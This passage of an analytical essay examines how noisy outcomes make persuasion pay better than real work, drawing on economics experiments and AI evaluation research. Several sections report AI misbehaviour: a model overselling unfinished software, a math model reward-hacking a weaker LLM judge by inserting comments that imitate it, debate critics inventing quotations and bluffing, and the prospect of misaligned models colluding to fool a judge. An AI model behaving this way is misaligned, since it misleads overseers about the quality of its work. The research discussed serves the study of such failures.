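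Outcome noise could affect agents differently when they exploit an automatic scorer than when they persuade a judge. Exploiting a flaw in the scorer usually works every time, and excuses don't change the score. With a judge, noise can also change how believable an excuse is, and so how well persuasion works.

Developers can train a model not to tamper with tests because tampering is usually a clear violation, but a flattering account of weak work may break no explicit rule. Claude Opus 4.5 took no shortcuts in Thaman's standard tasks, yet the Redwood Research post describes the same model playing down how much work it had left unfinished. Low rates of cheating on automatic tests are therefore weak evidence that a model won't oversell its work to a judge.

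Zaman and colleagues' results also suggest that findings from one setting may not generalise to another. In each of five environments, they ranked the six models by how much the models manipulated when the instructions allowed it. The average correlation between the rankings was only 0.055, and the correlation between the debate and sales rankings was −0.54.

### An experiment that would isolate outcome noise

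A direct test would vary how much success depends on work while keeping the average chance of success and the opportunity to persuade the same. Suppose a model runs a simulated shop and has 20 actions in each round, which it can spend studying its customers or polishing its report to a manager. A program decides the result at random, and the odds of a good result improve with the number of actions spent studying customers. Each action spent on the report adds 0.01 to the reward, whatever the result.

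| Condition | Success with no work | Success with full work | Reward per action of work | Relative return to persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 10% | 90% | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Noisy | 45% | 55% | 0.005 | 2 |
| Frequent failure | 10% | 55% | 0.0225 | 0.44 |

In each of the first two conditions, the chance of success with no work and the chance with full work average 50%. If the argument is correct about how noise changes the incentive, the model should spend more actions on the report in the noisy condition.

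The third condition separates this incentive from a reaction to failure. A model that puts in full effort will fail 45% of the time in both the noisy and frequent-failure conditions, but work is much more valuable in the frequent-failure condition. A model that responds to payoffs would therefore persuade mainly in the noisy condition, while one that turns to persuasion after repeated failure would do so about equally in both.

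Another check would be to cancel half of the rewards at random after the manager's decision. This would make rewards less predictable but halve the returns to both work and persuasion, so a risk-neutral model should divide its actions between them as before. If it shifted towards persuasion anyway, the cause would be something other than the relative return.

Researchers could tell the model the odds of success in half of the runs and let it learn them over many rounds in the rest. If the effect appeared only when the model had to learn the odds, that would suggest that noise had made the value of work hard to learn, not that the model had compared the returns from work and persuasion and chosen persuasion. Researchers could also count false statements in the reports to distinguish manipulation from harmless polish.

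Fixing the reward for reports keeps the opportunity to persuade constant, but the experiment then can't capture how noisy outcomes might make a judge more or less forgiving. A second version could replace the fixed rule with an LLM judge that sees both the result and the report. Comparing the two versions would show whether noise makes excuses more convincing. A third version could replace the report with a flaw in an automatic scorer that models could exploit for the same reward. This would test whether models treat gaming a score the same way as persuading a judge.

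The experiment would need about 200 independent runs of each condition for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false reports from 10% to 20% of runs. Roth and colleagues' difficulty test used only ten runs per setting.

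## Ways to reduce what persuasion earns

Evaluators can reduce the reward for persuasion without knowing exactly how much outcome noise encourages it. In the two-signal model, persuasion's relative return depends on how strongly it moves the evaluator's impression ($g$), how noisy outcomes and impressions are ($V_o$ and $V_i$), and how much the impression reflects real work ($d$). An evaluator can try to change any of these, or can give impressions less weight. Each of these changes has a drawback, and several are least effective in noisy tasks, where persuasion is rewarded most.

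### Hiding who decides

Agents can't aim persuasion at an evaluator they can't identify. De Janvry and colleagues tested this in an experiment with all 3,785 graduates working for two Chinese provinces on two-year contracts as rural clerks, teachers and nurses. Most wanted a permanent government job, which about 40% of such graduates eventually get. Each graduate had two supervisors, a Communist Party leader and an administrative leader, and both assigned work.

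The researchers randomly picked one of each graduate's two supervisors to be the evaluator, whose rating would count towards promotion. In September 2017 they told two thirds of the graduates who it was. The rest learned only that each supervisor was equally likely to be the evaluator. The researchers didn't tell the supervisors either. In June 2018 they collected ratings from both supervisors and from up to five colleagues, whose opinions had no effect on promotion.

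Because the evaluator was chosen at random, the two supervisors should have given similar ratings on average unless the graduates treated them differently. When graduates knew which supervisor was the evaluator, that supervisor rated them 0.16 points higher than the other did on a seven-point scale. De Janvry and colleagues report an effect of 0.24 standard deviations, which is about twice this gap because it measures how much the difference between the two supervisors' ratings changes when the evaluator role switches from one to the other. When graduates didn't know who the evaluator was, there was no significant gap.

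| Measure | Effect of hiding the evaluator |
|---|---|
| Colleagues' average rating (1 to 7) | +0.217 |
| Evaluator's rating (1 to 7) | +0.049 (not significant) |
| Other supervisor's rating (1 to 7) | +0.215 |
| Monthly pay, all graduates | +2.3% |
| Monthly pay, nurses only | +6.2% (just short of significance) |
| Chance of a permanent job | +1.4 percentage points (not significant) |

The rise in colleagues' ratings was about as large as the difference between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The extra pay came from bonuses, such as those for attendance and overtime. For nurses, it was worth nearly six more night shifts a month. The evaluators' own ratings hardly changed, probably because graduates did less for them personally but more of the work that both supervisors valued.

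Much of what graduates did for a known evaluator was useful. They reported that the share of their tasks coming from that supervisor was 3 percentage points higher, and they improved more in the areas that supervisor considered important. The evidence of flattery is less direct. About 15% of graduates called their relationship with their supervisors the hardest part of the job, and hiding the evaluator reduced that share by 3 percentage points. Coming from the same county as a known evaluator raised a graduate's rating by 0.19 points, but it made no detectable difference when the evaluator was hidden. This suggests that the connection helped only if graduates used it.

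In de Janvry and colleagues' model, a graduate's total time is fixed, so performance improves only as much as flattery falls. If graduates had done only useful work for a known evaluator, hiding the evaluator's identity would just have moved that work elsewhere. The better ratings and higher pay may therefore indicate that flattery fell. But colleagues and bonus rules may reward shared tasks more than tasks for one boss, in which case ratings and pay could rise without any change in flattery.

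The researchers lost 929 graduates (24.5%) before the final survey, mostly because a graduate or supervisor had changed posts. The losses were similar in both groups, and the main results held when the researchers adjusted for them, although the pay estimates became less precise. The comparisons between supervisors cover only about half the original graduates, because both supervisors had to answer the survey.

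The experiment shows that people respond to how much they gain from persuasion, but outcome noise was the same in both groups, so it doesn't show that noise increases that gain. A follow-up could compare the effect of hiding the evaluator in jobs with more reliable results and jobs with less reliable ones.

When two evaluators are equally likely to judge the work, a favour to one of them helps only half the time, so $g$ halves. The return on work that both value stays the same. In the noisiest case of the two-signal model, with an outcome variance of 4, persuasion's share of effort would fall from 80% to 67% with two equally likely evaluators and to 29% with ten.

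Hiding which evaluator will score the work doesn't reduce the gains from persuasion that works on every evaluator. If every LLM judge in a pool prefers confident wording, a model gains as much from sounding confident whether or not it knows which judge will score it. The method also requires several people who can judge the work about equally well. De Janvry and colleagues note that it may not help if one supervisor is clearly the best judge of performance and the organisation can identify that person.

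### Averaging more outcomes

An evaluator can also reduce $V_o$ by waiting for more results and averaging them. If each result has a variance of 4, averaging sixteen independent results cuts the variance to 0.25 and persuasion's share of effort from 80% to 20%.

This works much less well if the same luck affects many results. Suppose all sixteen of an analyst's picks are oil companies, so a fall in the oil price hurts them together. If the correlation between the luck in any two results is $\rho$, the average of $n$ results has a noise variance of

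$$V_o\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

The second term shrinks as results accumulate, but the first doesn't.

| Number of results | Persuasion's share, independent luck | Persuasion's share, correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 50% | 66% |
| 16 | 20% | 58% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 55% |

Comparing the analyst's picks with an index of oil shares would remove the luck the picks have in common. In the example with sixteen results, this would reduce the noise variance from about 1.4 to 0.18 and persuasion's share to about 15%. The method requires a good comparison group, which may not exist for a unique research project or a sales territory with unusual customers.

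If each result takes a year, the evaluator must set bonuses for sixteen years before the average is reliable, and may pay for bad work in the meantime. The evaluator also keeps meeting the agent. If each result comes with a new, independent impression, the average result and the average impression become more precise at the same rate, and persuasion's share stays at 80%. The head of a fund would do better to judge a year's picks together at one meeting than to meet after each pick.

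The evaluator must also decide in advance which results will count. If agents were free to submit only the best of sixteen results, and the noise had a variance of 4, luck alone would add about 3.5 points to that result on average, or about 3.5 times the standard deviation of quality in this example.

AI developers can sometimes easily average outcomes by running the same simulated task many times. If they instead average several scores from one LLM judge, they increase the relative return to persuasion, because this reduces $V_i$ but not the judge's consistent biases.

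### Committing to ignore lobbying

Milgrom and Roberts argued in 1988 that an organisation can discourage influence activities by limiting access to decision makers, changing its criteria to favour people who do well at productive work, or using direct financial incentives. They concluded that an efficiently designed organisation will turn to financial incentives only after trying the other two.

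An evaluator who ignores impressions completely makes persuasion worthless, but also loses information about quality. For the two-signal model, the table shows the return to work and the average squared error in the evaluator's estimate of quality when quality and impressions both have a variance of 1.

| Outcome noise ($V_o$) | Return to work, using impressions | Return to work, ignoring them | Error, using impressions | Error, ignoring them |
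|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.80 |

Ignoring impressions increases the return to work at both levels of noise. It also makes evaluations less accurate, and this loss is about eleven times as large in the noisy case. An evaluator in a noisy field who ignores impressions may stop the lobbying but still promote the wrong people, because the outcome is a poor substitute for what the agent could have explained.

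Powell (2012), in *An Influence-Cost Model of Firm Boundaries and Organizational Practices*, analysed when a closed door is worth this loss. In the model, one manager makes two decisions, and a second manager who wants something different can spend effort slanting the information they both receive. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the decisions the two managers want, $V_s$ the variance of the facts they are uncertain about, and $V_r$ the noise in the information. If both managers care equally about the decisions, with a weight of 1 in the model, closing the door is better when

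$$\Delta^2 > V_s + V_r.$$

Uncertainty about the facts makes listening more valuable. Noise in the information makes listening less valuable, but it also gives the second manager less reason to slant the information. If the uncertainty and the noise each have a variance of 1, listening is worthwhile when the managers are 1 unit apart but not when they are 2 units apart.

Evaluators are often tempted to break a promise not to listen, as in the earlier examples of promotions and credit scores. A firm can make the promise more believable by making it hard to break. Powell suggests cutting the staff who gather information, filling managers' schedules, or limiting the number and length of meetings. Promoting by seniority also leaves workers little to lobby for, but it gives them no reason to work harder. Promoting people for results in their current job does give them a reason, but the firm may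 pass over someone who would have done the new job better.

In surveys, firms with practices like these tend to perform worse. Powell argues that the practices may not be the cause, since firms with more internal conflict would perform worse anyway and also have more reason to adopt them. If so, forcing these firms to be more open could make their performance even worse.

### Keeping the criteria unpredictable

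An evaluator can still use all the evidence but prevent the agent from knowing in advance which parts will matter. The idea is at least as old as Jeremy Bentham's 1830 proposal for civil service examinations, in which candidates would study the whole syllabus because they couldn't predict the questions. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, worked out when the benefits of such secrecy outweigh its drawbacks.

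In one model, an employer wants an agent to do two tasks, but only the agent knows which one it finds easier. If both tasks pay the same known rate, the agent does only the easier one. Offering a choice of contracts doesn't solve the problem, because a contract that pays extra for one task also attracts agents who find that task easy. The employer can instead toss a coin to decide which task counts for more, after the agent has decided how much effort to put into each. An agent that dislikes risk will then work on both as insurance.

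Suppose only the task that wins the coin toss pays, at a rate $\beta$ per unit. If the harder task takes $\lambda$ times as much effort per unit and the agent's risk aversion is $r$, an agent who does some of both will do

$$\frac{\ln \lambda}{r\beta}$$

more units of the easier task. With a pay rate of 1 and a harder task that takes 10% more effort, an agent with risk aversion of 4 divides its output 53% to 47%. With risk aversion of 1 the split is 60% to 40%, and below about 0.2 the agent ignores the harder task completely.

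Keeping the criteria secret exposes the agent to extra risk, and the employer has to compensate the agent for it. Ederer and colleagues proved that known criteria are better if the agent has no private knowledge of its preferences, is too tolerant of risk, or works for an employer who has little need for both tasks to be done. Their numerical results show that secrecy is less attractive when measured performance is noisier. Paying for both tasks lets good luck on one make up for bad luck on the other. Basing pay mainly on one task gives up some of this protection, so outcome noise makes secrecy more expensive.

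In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues applied similar reasoning to AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. If developers know which tasks a benchmark covers, they have an incentive to train for those tasks and neglect others that users need. If the tasks are selected at random and kept secret, developers have a reason to train for everything they think might appear, even if they aren't risk-averse. Their training will still be too narrow if they expect the wrong tasks.

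Secrecy also conflicts with averaging. A score based on $k$ tasks has about $1/k$ of the variance of a score based on one, but if the evaluator reveals the tasks after each round, developers learn more about what to expect next time. Let $N$ be the number of possible tasks, $m$ the number of tasks revealed so far, and $B$ the largest possible difference between two models' scores on a task. For a developer who starts with accurate beliefs about which tasks matter, Truong and colleagues proved that the loss from narrow training is at most

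$$\frac{4Bm}{m+N}.$$

With 1,000 possible tasks, ten rounds of 10 tasks give a limit on the loss of 0.36$B$. Using 100 tasks per round makes the scores far more stable but raises the limit to 2$B$, which guarantees nothing because no loss can exceed $B$. The evaluator can recover some protection by continually adding tasks that the earlier tests missed.

Making evaluation criteria unpredictable does little to discourage persuasion that improves an agent's score on every criterion. For example, an analyst who doesn't know whether she will have to defend her forecasts or the spreadsheets behind them must prepare both, but charm will help her with either.

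### Judging the work itself

An evaluator who examines how the agent worked, as well as the outcome, can reward a good decision even when bad luck led to a poor outcome. In the two-signal model, examining the agent's work raises $d$. With an outcome variance of 4, raising $d$ from 0.5 to 1 cuts the relative return to persuasion from 1.33 to 0.8.

Closer examination can also give the agent more material to polish. If reading the full analysis instead of a summary raises $d$ from 0.5 to 1 but also raises $g$ from 1 to 2, the relative return to persuasion rises from 1.33 to 1.6. Reading more helps only if the evaluator gets better at recognising good work faster than the agent gets better at imitating it.

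*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Google DeepMind, August 2026) shows how an evaluator can fail even when it reads the whole solution. The researchers trained a language model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. Its reward came from a weaker LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which read each solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The researchers had an answer key but used it only to measure accuracy.

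The model's accuracy on new problems rose to about 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It learned to put comments in its solutions that imitated the judge or a critic. The comments appeared in about 90% of solutions 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Making the work easier to inspect didn't solve the problem. When the researchers asked the model to set out its solutions in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked at a lower level and fell quickly. They suspect that the format distracted the model from the mathematics. When the judge saw two solutions side by side, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster.

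Human evaluators usually learn what good work looks like by seeing how things turn out, which is difficult in noisy fields. A senior investor who has watched a hundred unpredictable picks may therefore have firm opinions about what makes a good analysis but little evidence for them. Some errors, such as arithmetic mistakes, are easy to recognise in any field. Judging the work is most useful where checks for such errors cover most of what matters.

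### Letting an opponent contest claims

Evaluators who can't find the flaws in an agent's work may recognise them when someone else points them out. Kenton and colleagues tested this by adding a critic to their mathematics training. The critic wrote a critique of each solution, and the judge read both before voting eight times on whether to accept the answer. The solver's reward was the share of votes that accepted its answer, and the critic's reward was the share that didn't. The researchers trained one model as both solver and critic and kept the judge unchanged.

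Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% with the judge alone to 74.7%, about 45% of the way to the 77.3% reached by training on the answer key. The critic made a larger difference after the peak, when accuracy stayed high instead of falling and the judge remained much better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. This is valuable because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy has peaked, and so can't tell when to stop training. Late in training, the solver that faced a critic didn't use the same tricks as the one trained with the judge alone, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

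Rewarding a critic for winning also gives it a reason to persuade. In early tests without a word limit, the critic learned that the judge favoured long critiques and won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers then limited critiques to 50 to 150 words, which kept training stable but may prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. Even with the limit, critics used bold type and capital letters and quibbled over the wording of problems. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no lasting difference, because its reward came from getting solutions rejected.

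The critic's honesty doesn't matter directly after training. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would keep only the model's first answer from the debate. They compare the ideal critic to a determined defence lawyer who looks for every weakness, whether or not the client is guilty. A dishonest critic can still do harm during training if it persuades the judge to reject good solutions.

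Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by removing its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Critics then invented quotations and bluffed about errors, and the judge often believed them. When the solver could reply to the critique, the weakened judge was nearly as accurate as the stronger judge was with a single critique. In early tests, the reply did not help the stronger judge.

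Critics also struggled to convince the judge even when they knew the correct verdict. A critic trained with the answer key learned to classify solutions accurately, but it improved only slowly when the researchers rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict. Critics that didn't learn alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than having no critic.

Training with a critic is slower, partly because only about half of each batch of examples improves the solver. The theory also assumes that both sides try to win, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with another 2026 study, by Wells and colleagues, in which training with a critic raised accuracy but made reward hacking worse. The critic's benefit therefore seems to depend on the models, the problems and the rules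 of the debate.

Competition mathematics has almost no outcome noise, since a solution is right or wrong however often the judge reads it. The noisy task from the opening example gives a rough idea of what a critic would have to achieve elsewhere. In that task, work becomes the better choice once persuasion succeeds after fewer than 18% of failures. Suppose a critic cuts persuasion's success rate from 30% to 10%, but also convinces the evaluator not to reward some real successes. Work is then the better choice only if the critic causes fewer than 45% of real successes to go unrewarded. In the predictable task, that limit is 89%.

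A critic also needs evidence. A mathematician can show the line where a proof goes wrong, and in the case of the analyst whose company lost its factory, an opponent could produce the fire safety report that the analyst had read. Without such evidence, neither side can establish whether a failure came from bad luck or bad work, and the evaluator may believe the better speaker.

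## Estimating the incentive to persuade from a domain's predictability

Under a few assumptions, the two-signal model gives an estimate of how much effort agents will put into persuasion, based on how repeatable results are in their domain. The estimate is easy to calculate but can be badly wrong when domains differ in more than their predictability.

### From repeatability to persuasion

Let $R$ be the reliability of outcomes, so that

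$$R = \frac{V_q}{V_q + V_o}, \qquad \frac{V_o}{V_q} = \frac{1-R}{R}.$$

In the model, the relative return to persuasion is $g\,V_o/V_i$. Suppose that work and persuasion cost the same and that the noise in the evaluator's impression has the same variance as quality, so $V_i = V_q$. The relative return is then $g(1-R)/R$, and persuasion's share of effort is

$$\frac{g(1-R)}{g(1-R) + R}.$$

When a unit of persuasion improves the impression as much as a unit of work improves the outcome, $g$ is 1 and the share is $1-R$. The table also shows the share when persuasion is half or twice as effective.

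| Reliability ($R$) | Half as effective ($g=0.5$) | Equally effective ($g=1$) | Twice as effective ($g=2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% | 20% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 80% | 89% |

Researchers can estimate $R$ by comparing the same agents' results in two periods. If quality stays constant and luck is independent, the correlation between the periods equals the reliability of one period. An evaluator who pools $n$ periods faces a reliability of

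$$R_n = \frac{nR}{1 + (n-1)R}.$$

Pooling weekly sales results can greatly reduce the predicted persuasion share. Stewart and Nandkeolyar (2006) found in *Adaptation and Intraindividual Variation in Sales Outcomes* that weekly performance varied more within individual salespeople than between them. The reliability of a single week is therefore below 0.5, and that share is above 50%. But even if weekly reliability were only 0.1, pooling fifty weeks with independent luck would raise reliability to 0.85 and cut the share to 15%.

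Luck in sales may not be independent from week to week. Most of the week-to-week variation in each salesperson's results came from referrals, which are potential customers sent by other people. If the same salespeople keep getting more referrals, a year's total will look more reliable than it is. If a manager hands out the referrals, salespeople also have a reason to persuade the manager. Stewart and Nandkeolyar found that referrals helped conscientious salespeople more, so luck and quality partly multiply, whereas the model only adds them.

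### Fund management

Fund companies are the agents and investors are their evaluators. The companies can try to earn higher returns, or they can market their funds. Returns are public and precisely measured, but very noisy.

Suppose a manager beats the market by 2% a year on average, and luck moves each year's result up or down with a standard deviation of 6%. The t-statistic divides the average result by its standard error, and researchers commonly treat a value of 2 as evidence of more than luck. After $n$ years, this manager's expected t-statistic is

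$$\frac{2}{6/\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{3},$$

which reaches 2 after 36 years. Even then, half of all managers with this much skill would fall short of 2 through bad luck. A manager would need about 73 years for an 80% chance of passing. Meanwhile, the same manager would trail the market in 37% of individual years and in 23% of five-year periods.

Reliability also depends on how much managers differ in skill. The table assumes that the standard deviation of true skill across managers is either 2% or 1% a year and that luck is independent from year to year.

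| Years in the record | Reliability, skill varies by 2% | Persuasion share | Reliability, skill varies by 1% | Persuasion share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 90% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 64% | 0.12 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 47% | 0.22 | 78% |
| 36 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.50 | 50% |

Actual rankings repeat less than the more optimistic columns imply. Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues (*U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*) followed 334 US funds that invested in large companies and ranked in the top half of their group in 2021. Only 15 of them (4.5%) stayed in the top half in each of the next four years. Random rankings would have kept about 21 there, and a yearly reliability of 0.1 about 35.

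Over a shorter period the result was the opposite. Of the large-company funds in the top half in 2023, 49% stayed there in both 2024 and 2025, about twice the 25% expected by chance. Funds with similar holdings rise and fall together, so several hundred funds may provide only a few independent tests of skill.

Ganti and colleagues also compared rankings across longer, separate periods, and we can use their figures to roughly estimate the correlation between periods. Among funds that didn't close, merge or change style, let $s$ be the share that stay in the same half of the ranking. If results follow bell curves, the correlation is $\sin(\pi(s - 0.5))$.

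| Type of US fund | 2020–2022 and 2023–2025 | 2016–2020 and 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All share funds | 0.00 | −0.11 |
| Large-company share funds | −0.49 | 0.17 |
| Intermediate investment-grade bond funds | 0.54 | 0.17 |
| High-yield bond funds | 0.07 | 0.43 |

Reliability can't be negative, so the −0.49 must reflect something the conversion leaves out, probably a change in which investment styles did well. The figures for share funds as a whole are close to zero, which would put the predicted persuasion share near 100%. The bond figures come from only about 100 to 140 funds each and vary widely between periods.

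### What fund companies spend on marketing

*Marketing Mutual Funds* (Roussanov, Ruan and colleagues, 2021) reports that marketing and distribution make up about a third of the cost of active fund management. The paper estimates a model in which investors learn about funds' skill but must spend effort searching for funds. In this model, marketing affects a fund's size nearly as much as performance and fees do.

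Marketing's one-third share of cost fits the idea that persuasion is well rewarded when results are noisy, but it is less than the conversion predicts. In the two-signal model, the cost of each activity rises with the square of the effort put into it, so if marketing takes a third of the cost and work takes the rest, marketing is about 41% of total effort. With a five-year record and skill that varies by 2%, the conversion predicts that marketing will be 64% of effort and 76% of cost.

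Some plausible changes would close the gap. The calculation assumed that noise in investors' impressions has a standard deviation of 2%, and raising this to 3.2% would give the observed share. Some of the remaining cost also pays for things other than better investment decisions. If half of it goes to administration and profit, marketing costs as much as real work and makes up 50% of effort. With these adjustments the model can fit the data, but this supports it less than a correct prediction would have.

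Marketing also helps investors find suitable funds, so not all of it is persuasion in the narrow sense. But when Roussanov and colleagues removed marketing from their model, investors did substantially better. Money moved towards cheaper funds, competition lowered fees, and each fund's size matched its skill more closely.

*The Economics of Mutual Fund Marketing* gives another reason to doubt that marketing mainly reduces search costs. Larger and better-known companies tend to assign more of their staff to marketing, although investors can already find them easily. The paper also cites Vanguard founder John Bogle's comment that marketing is particularly important when performance is largely luck.

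Investors might still learn something about skill from marketing. According to *Economics of Mutual Fund Marketing*, a set of slides on the same research, the amount of marketing doesn't predict a fund's performance. But in the slides' model, skilled funds market persistently and perform better. If that's right, a company's steady marketing could be a sign of skill even if its advertisements contained nothing useful.

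### Six domains compared

The table applies the conversion to six domains and marks each reliability figure and each sign of persuasion as data or an assumption. Every predicted share also assumes that $g$ is 1 and that the noise in impressions varies as much as quality does.

| Domain | Reliability of outcomes | Predicted persuasion share | Observed sign of persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software with complete tests | Near 1 (assumption) | Near 0% | None measured for complete tests |
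| Complex jobs with objective measures | 0.50 (data) | 50% | None measured |
| Sales | Below 0.5 for a week (data); 0.85 for a year (assumption) | Above 50%; 15% | Helpful behaviour influences managers' ratings (data, but partly real work) |
| US share funds | About 0 over three years (data) | Near 100% | Marketing is about a third of cost (data) |
| Long-range political forecasting | Near 0 (assumption) | Near 100% | None measured |
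| Research grants | 0 when the panel decides (assumption) | 100% | Promotional proposals win more often (data, but only an association) |

The figure for complex jobs is a meta-analytic estimate of how well objective performance measures agree when researchers repeat them. The assumption about forecasting comes from Kahneman and Klein's comparison of specialists with newspaper readers. It concerns average accuracy, so a few forecasters could still be reliably better than the rest.

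The 100% prediction for grants assumes that real work does not affect the proposal. If a unit of work improves the panel's impression half as much as a unit of persuasion does, the share falls to 67%.

The software row applies only if the tests cover everything that matters and the evaluator sees the results. In the experiment where students had ten minutes to judge each program, the programs' behaviour was perfectly repeatable, but the students saw only part of it. An estimate should therefore use the reliability of the evidence the evaluator sees, which may be much lower than the reliability of the outcome.

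A correlation between predictability and persuasion across these six domains would mean very little, because only sales and fund management have data in both columns, and their signs of persuasion are too different to put on one scale.

### When reliability is the wrong measure

Reliability can be low because outcomes are noisy or because the agents are very similar. Suppose outcome noise, impression noise and quality each have a variance of 1. Reliability is then 0.5, and the relative return to persuasion is 1. If the employer starts hiring more selectively and the variance of quality falls to 0.25, reliability drops to 0.2. The conversion now gives a relative return of 4, but the true figure, $g\,V_o/V_i$, is still 1.

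The error comes from assuming that impressions become less noisy whenever agents become more alike. The error could be large in fund management, where companies compete for good managers and may end up with managers of similar skill. Managers' rankings would then change a lot from one period to the next, even if each manager's work made a real difference.

Reliability also doesn't measure how much effort changes the outcome. If each unit of work adds $k$ to the outcome instead of 1, the relative return to persuasion becomes

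$$\frac{g\,V_o}{k\,V_i}.$$

With $R$ at 0.5 and $k$ at 0.25, persuasion's share is 80%, the same as in a domain with a reliability of 0.2 and full returns to work. An analyst who studies a company that hundreds of others follow may be in this position, because the stock price already reflects most of what the analyst could find.

A hospital may be in the opposite position. If all its nurses are equally well trained, differences in their patients' recovery will be mostly luck and reliability will be near zero, even though patients might do much worse if the nurses stopped trying. To estimate $k$, a researcher would have to change how much agents work, for instance by giving some of them more time, and compare the outcomes, because correlations between one year's ranking and the next don't measure the effect of effort.

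### Other differences between domains

Unpredictable domains often lack objective measures too, and poor measurement encourages persuasion even without luck. Grant panels and fully tested software differ in both predictability and measurement, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects. Fund management helps to separate them because returns are noisy but precisely measured, and its large marketing budgets suggest that persuasion can be common despite good measurement. The Redwood Research post describes the reverse case, in which AI models oversold unfinished software although luck had little to do with the result.

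Subjective ratings create a further problem because persuasion can make them more repeatable. In simple jobs, they have a test-retest reliability of about 0.83, compared with 0.50 for objective measures in complex jobs. Part of this difference may come from the jobs themselves, but a manager who likes the same employee every year will also give that employee similar ratings every year. If the manager likes the employee because of flattery, the flattery raises the reliability and so lowers the persuasion share that the conversion predicts, which is only 17% at a reliability of 0.83.

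Different domains also attract different people. Corgnet, Hernan-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *Against the Odds!*, suggest that risk-seekers are probably common among executives because of who chooses and gets those jobs. Persuasive people may also move into fields where results are a poor guide to ability. A survey would then find more persuasion in noisy fields even if noise didn't change how any individual behaved.

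Evaluators also differ in how easily they are persuaded. A household choosing a pension fund may be easier to sway than a professional fund buyer. The predicted persuasion share is 67% both in a domain with a reliability of 0.5 and a $g$ of 2 and in one with a reliability of 0.2 and a $g$ of 0.5. If researchers found equal amounts of persuasion in the two domains, they could wrongly conclude that noise didn't matter.

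How employers set pay can also hide the effect. If uncertainty leads firms to tie pay more closely to outcomes, as Prendergast argues, the return to persuasion will be lower in some of the least predictable jobs.

Comparisons within one industry would avoid many of these problems. A researcher could take companies that sell both share funds and bond funds to the same investors, measure how consistently each type's rankings repeat from year to year, and check whether the companies spend more on marketing the less consistent type. The bond figures from Ganti and colleagues are too unstable to show which type is more consistent, so the study would need many more years of rankings. It would also have to adjust for fees and investment risk, since a fund with low fees can rank well every year even if its manager has no skill.

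### When noise makes people work harder

The conversion assumes that agents work less as outcomes become noisier, but workers in Corgnet and Hernán-González's simulated workplace worked more. The researchers attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain.

Suppose a worker has a target of 10 units of pay, and each unit below the target matters twice as much as each unit above it. If the worker can reach 10 for certain, one more unit is worth 1. If a shock then adds or subtracts 3 units with equal probability, one more unit is worth 2 when the worker falls below the target and 1 when the worker lands above it. That averages 1.5, so the worker has a reason to do more.

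This doesn't necessarily reduce persuasion's share. If persuasion also brings in extra pay, loss aversion raises its value by the same 50%, and the relative return doesn't change. Persuasion's share falls only if the extra motivation applies to work alone. With a reliability of 0.2, the relative return would then fall from 4 to 2.7, and persuasion's share from 80% to 73%.

Employers may respond only a little to noise. In the earlier experiment, they cut the pay per unit of output by 8.1%, according to Corgnet and colleagues' 2023 paper. In a similar experiment by Chowdhury and Karakostas, they cut it by 12.7%, although the standard theory predicted a cut of about a third. If the return to persuasion stayed fixed, cuts of this size would raise its relative return by only 9% to 15%. An agent who had divided effort equally would then put 52% or 53% of it into persuasion.

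These figures cover only the change in pay rates, and the effect would be larger if the evaluator also relied more on impressions. In a third experiment, by Dohmen and colleagues, output risk didn't lead workers to ask for lower pay per unit. To remove possible distortions, Corgnet and colleagues ran a simpler test in which effort cost participants money and employers made no decisions. Participants stated the lowest fixed pay they would accept at different rates of performance pay. Their answers supported the theory that noise makes performance pay more expensive, even for participants who liked risk.

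Noise can also motivate workers who misjudge probabilities. González-Jiménez (2024) shows mathematically that if the misjudgment is systematic, an employer can increase motivation by adding risk to a contract, without paying more on average. For example, suppose extra work brings a 5% chance of a $1,000 bonus, worth $50 on average. A worker who treats 5% as 10% will value that chance at $100.

People may even keep working after the pay has become trivial. In *Working Too Much for Too Little*, Corgnet, Gächter and Hernán González (2020) gave participants a repetitive, effortful task. Participants persisted longest when the rewards were most random, which was also when the task was most stressful. A learner subject to the hot stove effect would have been more likely to give up, so models of simple learners may overstate how readily people abandon noisy work.

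Other evidence fits the original assumption better. In the experiment reported in *Principal–Agent Settings with Random Shocks*, employers relied on workers to repay good wages with effort. Adding random shocks reduced both wages and effort, even when employers could see the shocks and so could have allowed for them. This suggests that noise can damage trust as well as make effort harder to infer.

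None of these experiments measured persuasion. Together they show that the effect of noise on total effort depends on the setting, so it isn't safe to assume that noise reduces effort.

### The range of plausible estimates

The final table combines two of the uncertainties. The low estimate assumes that persuasion is half as effective as in the basic case and that each unit of work also improves the impression by 0.5. The high estimate assumes that persuasion is twice as effective and that work doesn't affect the impression.

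| Reliability | Low estimate | Basic estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.2 | 40% | 80% | 89% |

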